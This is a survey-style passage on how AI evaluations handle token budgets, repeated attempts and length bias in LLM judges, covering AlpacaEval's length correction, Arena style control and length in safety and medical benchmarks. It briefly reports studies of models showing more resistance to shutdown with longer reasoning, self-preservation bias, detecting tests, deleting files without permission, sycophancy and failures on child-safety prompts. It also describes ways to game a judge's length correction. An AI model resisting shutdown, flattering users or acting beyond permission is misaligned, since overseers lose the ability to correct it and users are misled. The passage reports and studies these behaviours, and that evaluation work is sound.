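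Runs without feedback still have the second advantage of counting as solved if any of their answers is correct. A real user who receives six different answers to a medical question has to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored these runs by their first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

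The judge's mistakes can also accumulate over many guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam this is a small problem. Measured against the consensus of two stronger models, the judge accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so if anything it was too strict. On HealthBench, the judge's scores differed from the consensus by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go equally in both directions. That holds for an average, but the study uses each run's best score, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be one that the judge overrated. If three equally good answers received independent errors of this size, the best score would be about 0.2 too high on average. The errors cluster by question, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but the gains from repeated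 answers on HealthBench are less trustworthy than the others.

The objection to giving models feedback and repeated attempts is much weaker for hacking tasks. Real attackers also get both, since they find out whether a password works or a file opens by trying it. The benchmarks where feedback most overstates a model's ability are therefore mostly not the ones that matter most for misuse.

### Curves that flatten

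Some models stop improving well before they use up their token budget. All six models reached a plateau on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and worried that its performance had not levelled off in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software. A rerun with 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon. In such cases a result at one budget is enough, though evaluators only know that because they tried a larger budget.

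A plateau can have several causes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones, Sonnet probably because it was stuck and Mythos because it had already completed most of the steps. The evaluation software can also produce a plateau. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsuccessful runs ended because the agent kept repeating an answer, and a larger budget would not have helped those runs unless the agent changed its approach.

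Restarting a task sometimes helps when continuing the same run does not. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing the largest budget among ten separate runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it. The average success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, although noise in the judge's scoring may account for part of that gain. It rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only by about three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Long mathematics and software tasks need most of the budget in one run. Newer models generally gained less from restarts than older ones.

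Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that results plateaued in every release period he examined, but that newer models could generally use more tokens before reaching the plateau. His curves combine the best results of different models at each level of token use, so part of the flattening may reflect which models use many tokens. Still, the upward trend agrees with AISI's findings, and it means a budget large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

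*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) suggests that some models improve with extra computation only up to the most they used on any task in training, while certain recent models keep improving beyond that point. Tillman argues that this makes dangerous-capability evaluations much harder, because an evaluator could not assume that performance levels off at the length of the longest runs the developer used in training.

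### Attackers with little money

Results at 50 or 100 million tokens are relevant even to the threat from a lone criminal with a small budget. A 50-million-token run costs $10 on average, which almost anyone with access to the model can afford. Prices are also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability falls about 73-fold per year at the median, though his estimates vary widely with the score chosen and the method. At that rate, a $10 run would cost about 14 cents a year later.

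The objection is stronger for budgets far larger than these. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software from scratch. A success at that scale is better evidence of what a well-funded group could do than of what an individual could. This is a reason to publish the whole curve, because its low-budget end shows what someone with few tokens can do, and a report that gives only the score at the cap omits that.

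Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In the five-run example, suppose each run stops when it succeeds or reaches its budget. With a budget of 0.8 million tokens, the five runs use 4 million in total and produce one success. With a budget of 12 million, they use 39.8 million and produce three successes, or about 13 million tokens per success. An attacker who can start again freely is therefore better off with short runs, even though each has only a one-in-five chance of success.

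To estimate capability without overspending, AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. In this example, an evaluator following that advice would choose a budget of 0.8 million tokens and measure a score of 20%, although the agent can reach 60%. The lowest cost per success shows how cheaply someone could attack, not how much the model can do.

### When longer reasoning changes the answer

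The cumulative curve can't show that extra tokens lower accuracy, because it still counts a run as correct when the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. To detect a drop in accuracy, evaluators have to collect a separate final answer at each length.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy at different lengths of hidden reasoning. In one set-up they told the model how much to reason, and in another they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. In one test, each question states that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematics, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the ranked set-up when the question contained five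 distractions.

The ranked results are harder to interpret because confusion may itself cause a model to write more. The researchers had also designed these tests to reveal a decline, and they found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that longer reasoning does not consistently improve accuracy in newer models either, including some that handle images.

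Gema and colleagues also tested models' attitudes to being shut down, which matters more for safety evaluations. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1. An evaluator who tested the models only with short reasoning would have missed the change in Sonnet 4. However, the researchers chose this test from a set of 15 because it showed clear trends, and most of the others gave flat or noisy results. The test also measures what a model writes about shutdown, which may not match what an agent would do.

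Other research has found that reasoning makes models safer. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models had to piece together a harmful intention from material spread across a long text. More reasoning effort raised the share of safe responses at every text length, with diminishing gains. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less self-preservation with more reasoning, the opposite of the Sonnet 4 result. In one comparison, the rate was 41.6% with extended reasoning and 85.6% without it. But some models used the reasoning to work out that they were being tested, which may partly explain the lower rate.

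*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a simple classifier could often predict whether a model would refuse from its internal state at the first reasoning token. Across four open-weight models, when given one eventual refusal and one eventual compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. This suggests that many refusals would stay the same at any reasoning budget, though it doesn't prove that later reasoning has no effect.

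In *The Hot Mess of AI*, some of the same researchers (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) split a model's error into a consistent part and a random part, and called the random share of the total "error-incoherence". They sampled at least 30 answers to most questions. When a model reasoned for longer on its own, its errors were more random, though its accuracy was about the same. When the researchers gave it a larger reasoning budget, its errors became somewhat less random. Answer length and reasoning budget can therefore have opposite associations with the same property, so a study that measures one can't stand in for a study that measures the other. Evaluators who test long reasoning also need more samples per question, because a single answer is a less reliable guide to what the model usually does.

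### How evaluators set budgets in practice

METR runs each model six times per task, with a limit on tokens and time, and then checks whether the model had enough tokens. In its comparison of agent software, the starting budgets were 8 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR's approach is a compromise between the two positions, because it publishes one time horizon per model at each success rate, but only after looking at how performance changed with token use.

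Developers disclose much less. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources dated up to May 2026, including developers' reports, benchmark papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 omitted the token budget and 28 omitted the number of answers the model could submit. Anthropic did report a limit of 1 million tokens per task for Mythos Preview on TerminalBench, and Moonshot AI reported 96,000 reasoning tokens and 120 turns for Kimi K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam. Without such figures, a reader can't tell where a developer's score belongs on another group's curve of scores against token budgets.

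McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide shared range, which keeps the results comparable, as a single budget would, and shows whether they depend on the budget. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is working on identifying "minimum informative budgets", the point at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. It is also trying to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs. That may be difficult for hacking tasks, since about 8% of the tasks in AISI's work with Irregular were never solved at 10 million tokens but were solved at least once by 50 million.

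## The case for removing length from judges' scores

Even when a judge receives complete answers, length bias can raise the score of the longer one. Some researchers therefore estimate how much of a judge's preference comes from length and remove that part from the score. They argue that padding doesn't help the reader, so it shouldn't raise the score. Rewarding padding also gives developers less reason to improve a model, because they can raise its score by making it wordier.

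The main corrections for length come from leaderboards that rank chatbots by how much judges or users like their answers, not from safety benchmarks. But the statistical problem is similar wherever a judge compares texts of different lengths.

### Early evidence of length bias

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested LLM judges with padded answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original one. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer as better. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23, and GPT-4 failed on two.

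Ordinary answers of different lengths usually differ in substance too, so a preference for the longer one may be correct. Saito and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4 with human annotators and found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did (*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, 2023).

The bias can also spread from judges to models. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, one of which a person or a judge has marked as better. Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the usual training reward with one based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary preference training. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, note that models trained with direct preference optimization, a common way of training on such pairs, may write answers much longer than both the preferred and the rejected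 examples.

Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that win rates for a group of mid-sized models correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in their answers. This may not be strong evidence of length bias, because repeating a list makes an answer longer but adds few unique tokens, and a model that uses many different words may also be saying more.

### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

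AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions of the kind people give chatbots. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

AlpacaEval's original designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because human annotators had shown a similar preference for long answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference with answers far longer than human readers would probably reward. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

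They answer this with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an outcome from a sum of terms. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, the predicted probability that m wins is

$$q = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_x}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

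The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), turns a sum u into a probability, which is 50% when u is 0, higher when u is positive and lower when u is negative. Here Δ_x is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's.

The model term is the general advantage of one model over the other. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, for instance if it is better at coding than at other tasks. It is meant to reduce unexplained variation, which makes the other estimates more precise.

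Dividing Δ_x by its standard deviation puts each length difference from the baseline in units of standard deviations. The tanh function then compresses the result to between −1 and 1. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh because extra length should have diminishing returns. A judge biased towards long answers may favour 600 words over 300, but is unlikely to favour 3,300 over 3,000 as strongly.

The researchers first fit the difficulty values γ_x using all the models together. They then keep those values fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores. With 120 models, they would estimate 1,165 coefficients from 96,600 judgments.

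To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the remaining prediction over all instructions:

$$\mathrm{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the model and instruction terms are both 0 and the length term is 0.8. The raw win rate is logistic(0.8), or 69%, and the corrected rate is logistic(0), or 50%. According to the regression, the two models are equally good, and the 19 points above 50% came entirely from length.

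A length term of 0.8 could arise if φ were 1.05 and the answers were one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, because tanh(1) is about 0.76. If the answers were two standard deviations longer, the predicted raw win rate would rise only to 73%. Without the tanh function, it would be 89%.

The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 60% into 40%. A win rate divided by answer length would generally have neither property.

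### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues asked each model to answer the same instructions as concisely as possible, and then in as much detail as possible. This change in the prompt alone had a large effect on the raw win rates.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
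| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

On the raw scores, Claude 2.1 scored higher when asked for detail than GPT-4 Turbo did when asked to be concise. After the correction for length, GPT-4 Turbo led by more than 11 points. Across all the models, the correction reduced the normalised standard deviation of the scores under different prompts from about 25% to 10%.

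The correction worked better for some models than for others. It cut the gap between the two prompts from 41.4 points to 9.7 for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 10.9 to 0.2 for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that isn't in the table above. But Claude 2.1 still gained 12.1 points from the request for detail, down from 15.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain rose from 5.4 to 6.2. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A model that tries to be as brief as possible may leave out something useful, and its corrected score should then fall.

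Models with shorter answers rose on the public leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of the open model Mistral that Snorkel had trained on preferences wrote more than twice as much as GPT-4. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it lost eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider the overall pattern consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias, though it doesn't show that their developers intended this.

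Correcting for length also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models in common, the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The closer agreement suggests that the GPT-4 judge had been rewarding length more than the voters did. It can't establish that the corrected score is free of length bias, because Arena voters also favour long answers.

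### Exploiting the correction

A developer can manipulate a length correction by cutting a model's answers to a few characters wherever they are likely to lose, and leaving intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. Short answers then lose and answers of equal length win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length.

Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. They then added a small penalty on large length coefficients so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model term first. The penalty reduced the manipulated score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on ordinary models' scores.

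They also tested two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate averages results separately for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then combines the two averages. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Score | Points gained by cutting weak answers | Sensitivity to prompts about length | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
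|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

The balanced rate is easy to manipulate because a few long answers can determine half the score. Length normalisation resists this manipulation better than the regression does, but it does somewhat worse on the other two measures.

The same weakness could appear without any manipulation. If a low output cap cuts off many of a model's answers and those truncated answers lose, the regression may attribute some of the losses to short length and raise the model's score. Before applying a length correction, an evaluator should therefore check how many answers reached the cap.

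### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena used a similar method to correct the votes of human judges. Its ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each chatbot a strength β and predicts each vote from the difference in strength between the two chatbots. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, adds features of the two answers to the prediction:

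$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathrm{logistic}(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z)$$

The vector z contains the differences between the answers in four features: token length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The coefficients γ measure how much each feature affects the vote. The ranking uses only the strengths β, estimated after allowing for style.

LMSYS divides each difference between two answers by the sum of their two values before normalising it. A 20-token difference is therefore small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40.

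Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's would win about 56% of the votes.

The ranks below come from the overall leaderboard, where models can tie.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
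|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Correcting for length alone would have dropped Grok-2-mini nine places. But Claude 3 Opus rose mainly because of the formatting correction, so a change in a style-controlled ranking can't be read as the effect of length.

The site, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, still uses style control. In April 2026, Arena released its past leaderboards for text, vision, search and documents with and without style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page on a third-party tracking site, lists the style-controlled text leaderboard as the default view in late October 2026.

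Arena doesn't apply the same correction everywhere, and it has added others. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary ranking by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two more biases in votes from a new kind of comparison. Voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

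### What the regressions assume

A corrected score is a prediction about answers that the models didn't write. It is reliable only if the regression describes the effect of length correctly, the data include enough answers of similar length, and length isn't a proxy for quality.

The shape of the estimated length effect depends partly on the formula chosen. AlpacaEval's formula treats a difference of 20 tokens the same whether the answers are short or long. Arena's treats the difference between 20 and 40 tokens as 17 times as large as the one between 500 and 520. Both formulas also assume that extra length always moves the judge's scores in the same direction, so neither fits a judge that scores medium-length answers above both short and very long ones.

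The effect may also depend on the request, as it did on Arena's search leaderboard. In a 2025 extension of style control to emojis and tone, Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Someone who asks for a detailed report likewise wants a longer answer, but a regression with one length coefficient for all requests will treat the extra detail as style.

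Overlap in length matters because the regression has to predict the win rate at equal length. Suppose a model's answers are always either one or two standard deviations longer than the baseline's. The model wins 69% of comparisons when its answers are one standard deviation longer. The table shows the equal-length win rate that AlpacaEval's formula would predict for three possible win rates at two standard deviations. The calculation ignores the instruction term and the penalty on large coefficients.

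| Win rate at two standard deviations | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| 71% | 61% |
| 73% | 52% |
| 76% | 37% |

A five-point difference in the measured rate changes the corrected rate by 24 points and reverses which model looks better. With a few hundred judgments in each group, chance alone could produce that five-point difference. Before relying on a corrected score, an evaluator should therefore plot the length differences and check that a reasonable number are close to zero.

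The assumption about quality is the hardest to defend. Suppose half the instructions in a test ask one question and half ask three. When there is one question, the tested model and the baseline write equally good answers of the same length, and the judge prefers each equally often. When there are three, the tested model answers all of them while the baseline answers only one. The tested model's answers are then one standard deviation longer, and it wins 80% of these comparisons because it has done more of what the user asked.

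The raw win rate is 65%. But a regression with only model and length terms fits the data perfectly with a model term of 0 and a length coefficient of 1.82. The corrected win rate is therefore 50%, and the tested model gets no credit for answering the other two questions. AlpacaEval's instruction term might recover some of the difference if many other models also beat the baseline on the triple questions, but it would recover little if the tested model were unusual in answering them fully.

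LMSYS acknowledges the same problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Its own results show how leaving out a variable can mislead. When the regression included formatting but not length, lists had a coefficient of 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031, so most of what looked like a preference for lists was associated with length. Adding a measure of substance might reduce the length coefficient in the same way. LMSYS planned randomised trials to settle the question, but in its 2025 work on tone, Arena still described the analysis as observational.

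Other methods also separate substance from length. Hu and colleagues (2024) split a judge's preference into a part that depends on how much information an answer contains and a part that doesn't. In July 2026, Arena began checking the facts in answers directly. Its system extracts claims that a web search can verify, estimates the probability that each is true, and favours the answer with the higher average probability. By default, the resulting leaderboard gives factuality a weight of 25% and human preference the other 75%.

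Averaging factuality over claims prevents a long answer from winning just by containing more of them, but it can also hide errors. An answer with three false claims out of 20 would score better than one with a single false claim out of five, even though it would leave readers with more false beliefs. Measuring substance directly avoids assuming that length adds no quality, but evaluators still have to decide how much weight to give the amount of substance.

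### Use in safety benchmarks

Length correction has become common in work on general chatbot quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes another preference leaderboard, has a section on style control. Zhao and colleagues use the length-controlled AlpacaEval score as their main evidence that a training method works. No well-known safety benchmark appears to have used this kind of regression in 2025 or 2026, though a smaller one may have. HarmBench's attack success rate, for example, includes an output limit in its definition but no correction for answer length.

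In October 2026, Arena introduced a safety-related leaderboard, the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models on failures such as deleting files without permission, using 90,000 real agent sessions. A correction for answer length wouldn't transfer directly to this kind of score. Session length could still be a confound, because an agent that takes 200 actions has more opportunities to delete a file than one that takes ten.

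Applying the regression to refusals would be a mistake. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests. The first refuses 90 and the second refuses 50. Every refusal is 40 tokens long, and every other answer contains 600 tokens of harmful instructions. The attack success rates are 10% and 50%, and the difference is real. But length alone predicts every verdict, so the regression can attribute the entire difference to length and make the models look equally safe.

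LMSYS mentions words associated with refusal as another style feature that a regression could include. Controlling for these words could show how much refusals affect a model's rank on a helpfulness leaderboard, but on a safety leaderboard it would remove the effect of the behaviour that the evaluator is trying to measure.

The correction makes more sense for a rubric judge that grades how harmful an answer is. An evaluator could estimate the judge's length effect from answers of different lengths that human graders rate as equally harmful. This would avoid comparing refusals with full instructions, so differences in harm would be much less likely to be mistaken for an effect of length. The estimate would still depend on the human graders not sharing the judge's bias, which is why some researchers instead test judges on pairs of texts with the same meaning.

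## The case for treating length as part of quality or harm

Correcting a score for length is a mistake if the longer answer scored higher because it gave more information. An answer about treating a burn is more useful if it also explains when to see a doctor, and a length correction can remove the credit for that advice.

### Splitting quality into desirability and information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that a judge's view of an answer has two parts. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. For an answer z to an instruction x, as seen by a judge e, they assume

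$$Q_e(z|x) \propto D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)$$

Here Q is quality, D is desirability and H is information mass, estimated with conditional entropy, which measures how much information the answer contains beyond what the instruction determines. Repeating a paragraph makes an answer longer but adds no information.

To test the first part, they used different prompts to vary how desirable GPT-4's answers were while keeping the entropy about the same. The judge, also GPT-4, compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. Answers that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of irrelevant detail won far less than half the time. An answer pasted three times also won less than half the time, so this judge was not simply choosing the longer text.

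With Llama 3 8B, a weaker judge, the tripled answers had a much higher win rate, while Llama 3 70B gave results similar to GPT-4's. The claim that length affects win rates through information therefore seems to hold only for strong judges. In the 2023 repeated-list test, padding likewise affected GPT-4's judgments much less than GPT-3.5's.

To test the second part, Hu and colleagues compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with concise and detailed ones. Entropy and win rate were both highest for the detailed answers and lowest for the concise ones. They also had GPT-4 answer the same instructions within five ranges of length, to build reference answers for a new benchmark, and these answers show the relationship in finer steps.

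| Words requested | Average words | Entropy | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 364 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 414 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 435 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 447 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 456 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

From the first row to the last, word count grew more than sixfold, but entropy grew by only a quarter. The raw win rate rose with entropy until the last row, where it fell. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent. That is plausible, but without a separate measure of desirability, the theory can explain any fall in the win rate this way.

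Entropy also doesn't measure whether information is true, so an invented drug dose may add as much entropy as a correct one. In the theory, the error lowers desirability instead, so information mass alone can't show that a longer answer should have won.

### Comparing answers of similar length

AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues' alternative to a regression, uses the five sets of answers in the table as references. The judge compares a 700-word answer with the reference of 600 to 800 words and a 150-word answer with the shortest reference, so it never has to compare a short answer with a very long one.

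They checked the method against the votes of 25 people who work in technology and know language models well. GPT-4 wrote three sets of answers: concise, detailed, and "enhanced" (detailed, relevant and logical). The table gives each set's win rate, first against the usual AlpacaEval reference and then against references of similar length.

| Answers | People, usual reference | Judge, usual reference | Length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
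|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People favoured detail almost as strongly as the judge did. This supports the view that the extra length was worth something to readers, unless they shared the judge's bias. When lengths were matched, the judge came within about one point of the human votes.

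Hu and colleagues also argue that the length-controlled score is unreliable, because it differs from the human votes on the usual comparison by 16 points on average. But the score estimates what would happen at equal length, so human votes on answers of matched length are a fairer standard. The average gap from those votes is under six points, though the score is still more than nine points too low for the enhanced answers. The correction may have removed some real quality along with the length.

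The matched comparison also gives an estimate of how much preference training improves answers apart from making them longer. For three sizes of the open model TÜLU 2, direct preference optimization raised the ordinary win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, and the win rate against references of similar length by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of the improvement remained, although the two sets of gains were measured against different opponents and aren't strictly comparable.

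AdapAlpaca has its own weaknesses. Its length ranges are 200 words wide, so a 390-word answer can still be compared with a 210-word one. A reference answer written to fill 900 words may contain padding, which makes it easier to beat. A model whose answers are longer because they contain more information gets no credit for the extra material, since the reference answers are longer too. Matching lengths controls for length, even though the theory behind AdapAlpaca treats length as a sign of information.

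Adding desirability and information makes little sense for harm scores, because a 500-word refusal contains plenty of information and no harm. A harm score should depend on how much of the information would help someone do damage, and several safety studies from 2026 show how hard that is to separate from length.

### Longer answers in child-safety tests

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children. In some, the user wants help deceiving or exploiting a child, and in others, a young person is in crisis or has become emotionally dependent on the model. Three judge models score each answer from 1 to 5, and a weighted average of at least 1.7 counts as a failure. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4.

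Failing answers were generally longer than passing ones, most clearly for Grok 4.1. Parents and clinicians labelled answers from five of the models, and the answers they rejected also tended to be longer. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues think this is because a model that accepts a risky premise then elaborates on it.

One of their examples fits that explanation, because the failing answer contained something the passing answer did not. A user asked for help building a bot to preserve the "memories" of an AI companion. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking both began by explaining that the AI had no such memories to lose. Claude then suggested seeing a therapist and scored 1.0, while Kimi gave advice on building the bot and scored 2.0.

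The human labels are weaker support than they seem because they aren't independent of the judges' verdicts. The researchers chose the judges' weights and threshold to match human labels, and showed labelled examples to the judges. The length comparison also pools all the prompts for each model. If some topics draw answers that are both longer and worse, length and failure could appear related even if they were unrelated within each topic.

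### Sycophancy and length in Gemini models

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, in eight versions of Google's Gemini. The full audit covers 8,830 answers to 350 prompts, and the analysis of length uses a sample of 1,200. Keough reports Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

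Over the whole sample, the correlation between length and the sycophancy score was only +0.178. It was much stronger in two of the seven categories of prompt, at +0.548 where users claimed authority to push a false statement and +0.510 where they wanted help with something unethical. Where users demanded praise for their intellect or abilities, it was −0.163, because the most sycophantic answers were short and gushing. An overall correlation can therefore hide strong and even opposite relationships within categories.

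Keough correctly argues that a judge biased by length alone would produce a positive correlation in every category, but a judge could still have a length bias that the short, gushing answers outweigh in one category. The negative correlation is also imprecise. If that category supplied about a seventh of the sample, −0.163 is only about two standard errors from zero.

The correlations also mix answers given under different instructions. One instruction, which made models write out a series of checks before answering, lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.42. If the measured length includes those checks, they made some of the less sycophantic answers longer, and the correlation between length and sycophancy in ordinary answers might be stronger than reported.

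### Refusals and medical answers

If a judge treats length itself as a sign of harm, it would be expected to give long refusals worse scores than short ones. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, provide some evidence against such a bias. They trained some models to give a fixed refusal and others to explain why a request was harmful, then had a judge score the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5. Llama 3 8B averaged 2.60 after training on fixed refusals and 2.35 after training on explanations. But these averages include harmful answers as well as refusals, so the model trained on explanations may have scored lower because it refused more often.

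Two versions of Mistral 7B allow a cleaner comparison because almost none of their answers were harmful. One was trained on an existing set of preferred answers, and the other on answers selected to be both safe and informative, a standard that counted against terse refusals. Both averaged 1.00, the best possible score. If the second version wrote longer refusals, as its training encouraged, the judge didn't penalise the extra length.

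In medicine, longer answers can be more popular and more often wrong. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices that clinicians made between pairs of answers from 13 language models. The preferred answers were systematically longer. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2, with negative ratings marking a clinically meaningful failure.

| Failure rate | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
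|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.1% | 49.6% |
| Harmlessness | 22.6% | 49.7% |

The difference is large, but the longer answers may have come from harder cases. Accuracy failures rose from 23.7% on short case descriptions to 38.7% on long ones. The models also received different mixes of cases, and some models had to interpret heart recordings, a task on which about 90% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness.

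Comparing two answers to the same case removes much of this problem. In the 5,162 such comparisons with harmlessness ratings, the clinician rated the chosen answer as safer 54% of the time, equally safe 42%, and less safe 4%. Preference is therefore an unreliable guide to safety, but clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered more harmful.

Elhassan and colleagues then tried to predict the clinicians' choices. Accuracy and harmlessness gave a fit of 0.551, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Length, clarity and completeness together gave 0.588. A model with all these features, plus two for cautious behaviour that added almost nothing, reached only 0.731, so the two groups largely explain the same choices. Completeness also has medical value, since a complete answer may include a warning that a shorter one omits. These results therefore don't show that clinicians chose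 answers mainly for their presentation.

Medical rubrics often include completeness for the same reason. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and grade one another's answers from 0 to 5. Completeness was one of five criteria, so an extra point for it raised the average by 0.2. The rubric is meant to give a higher score to an answer that is longer because it covers more of the question.

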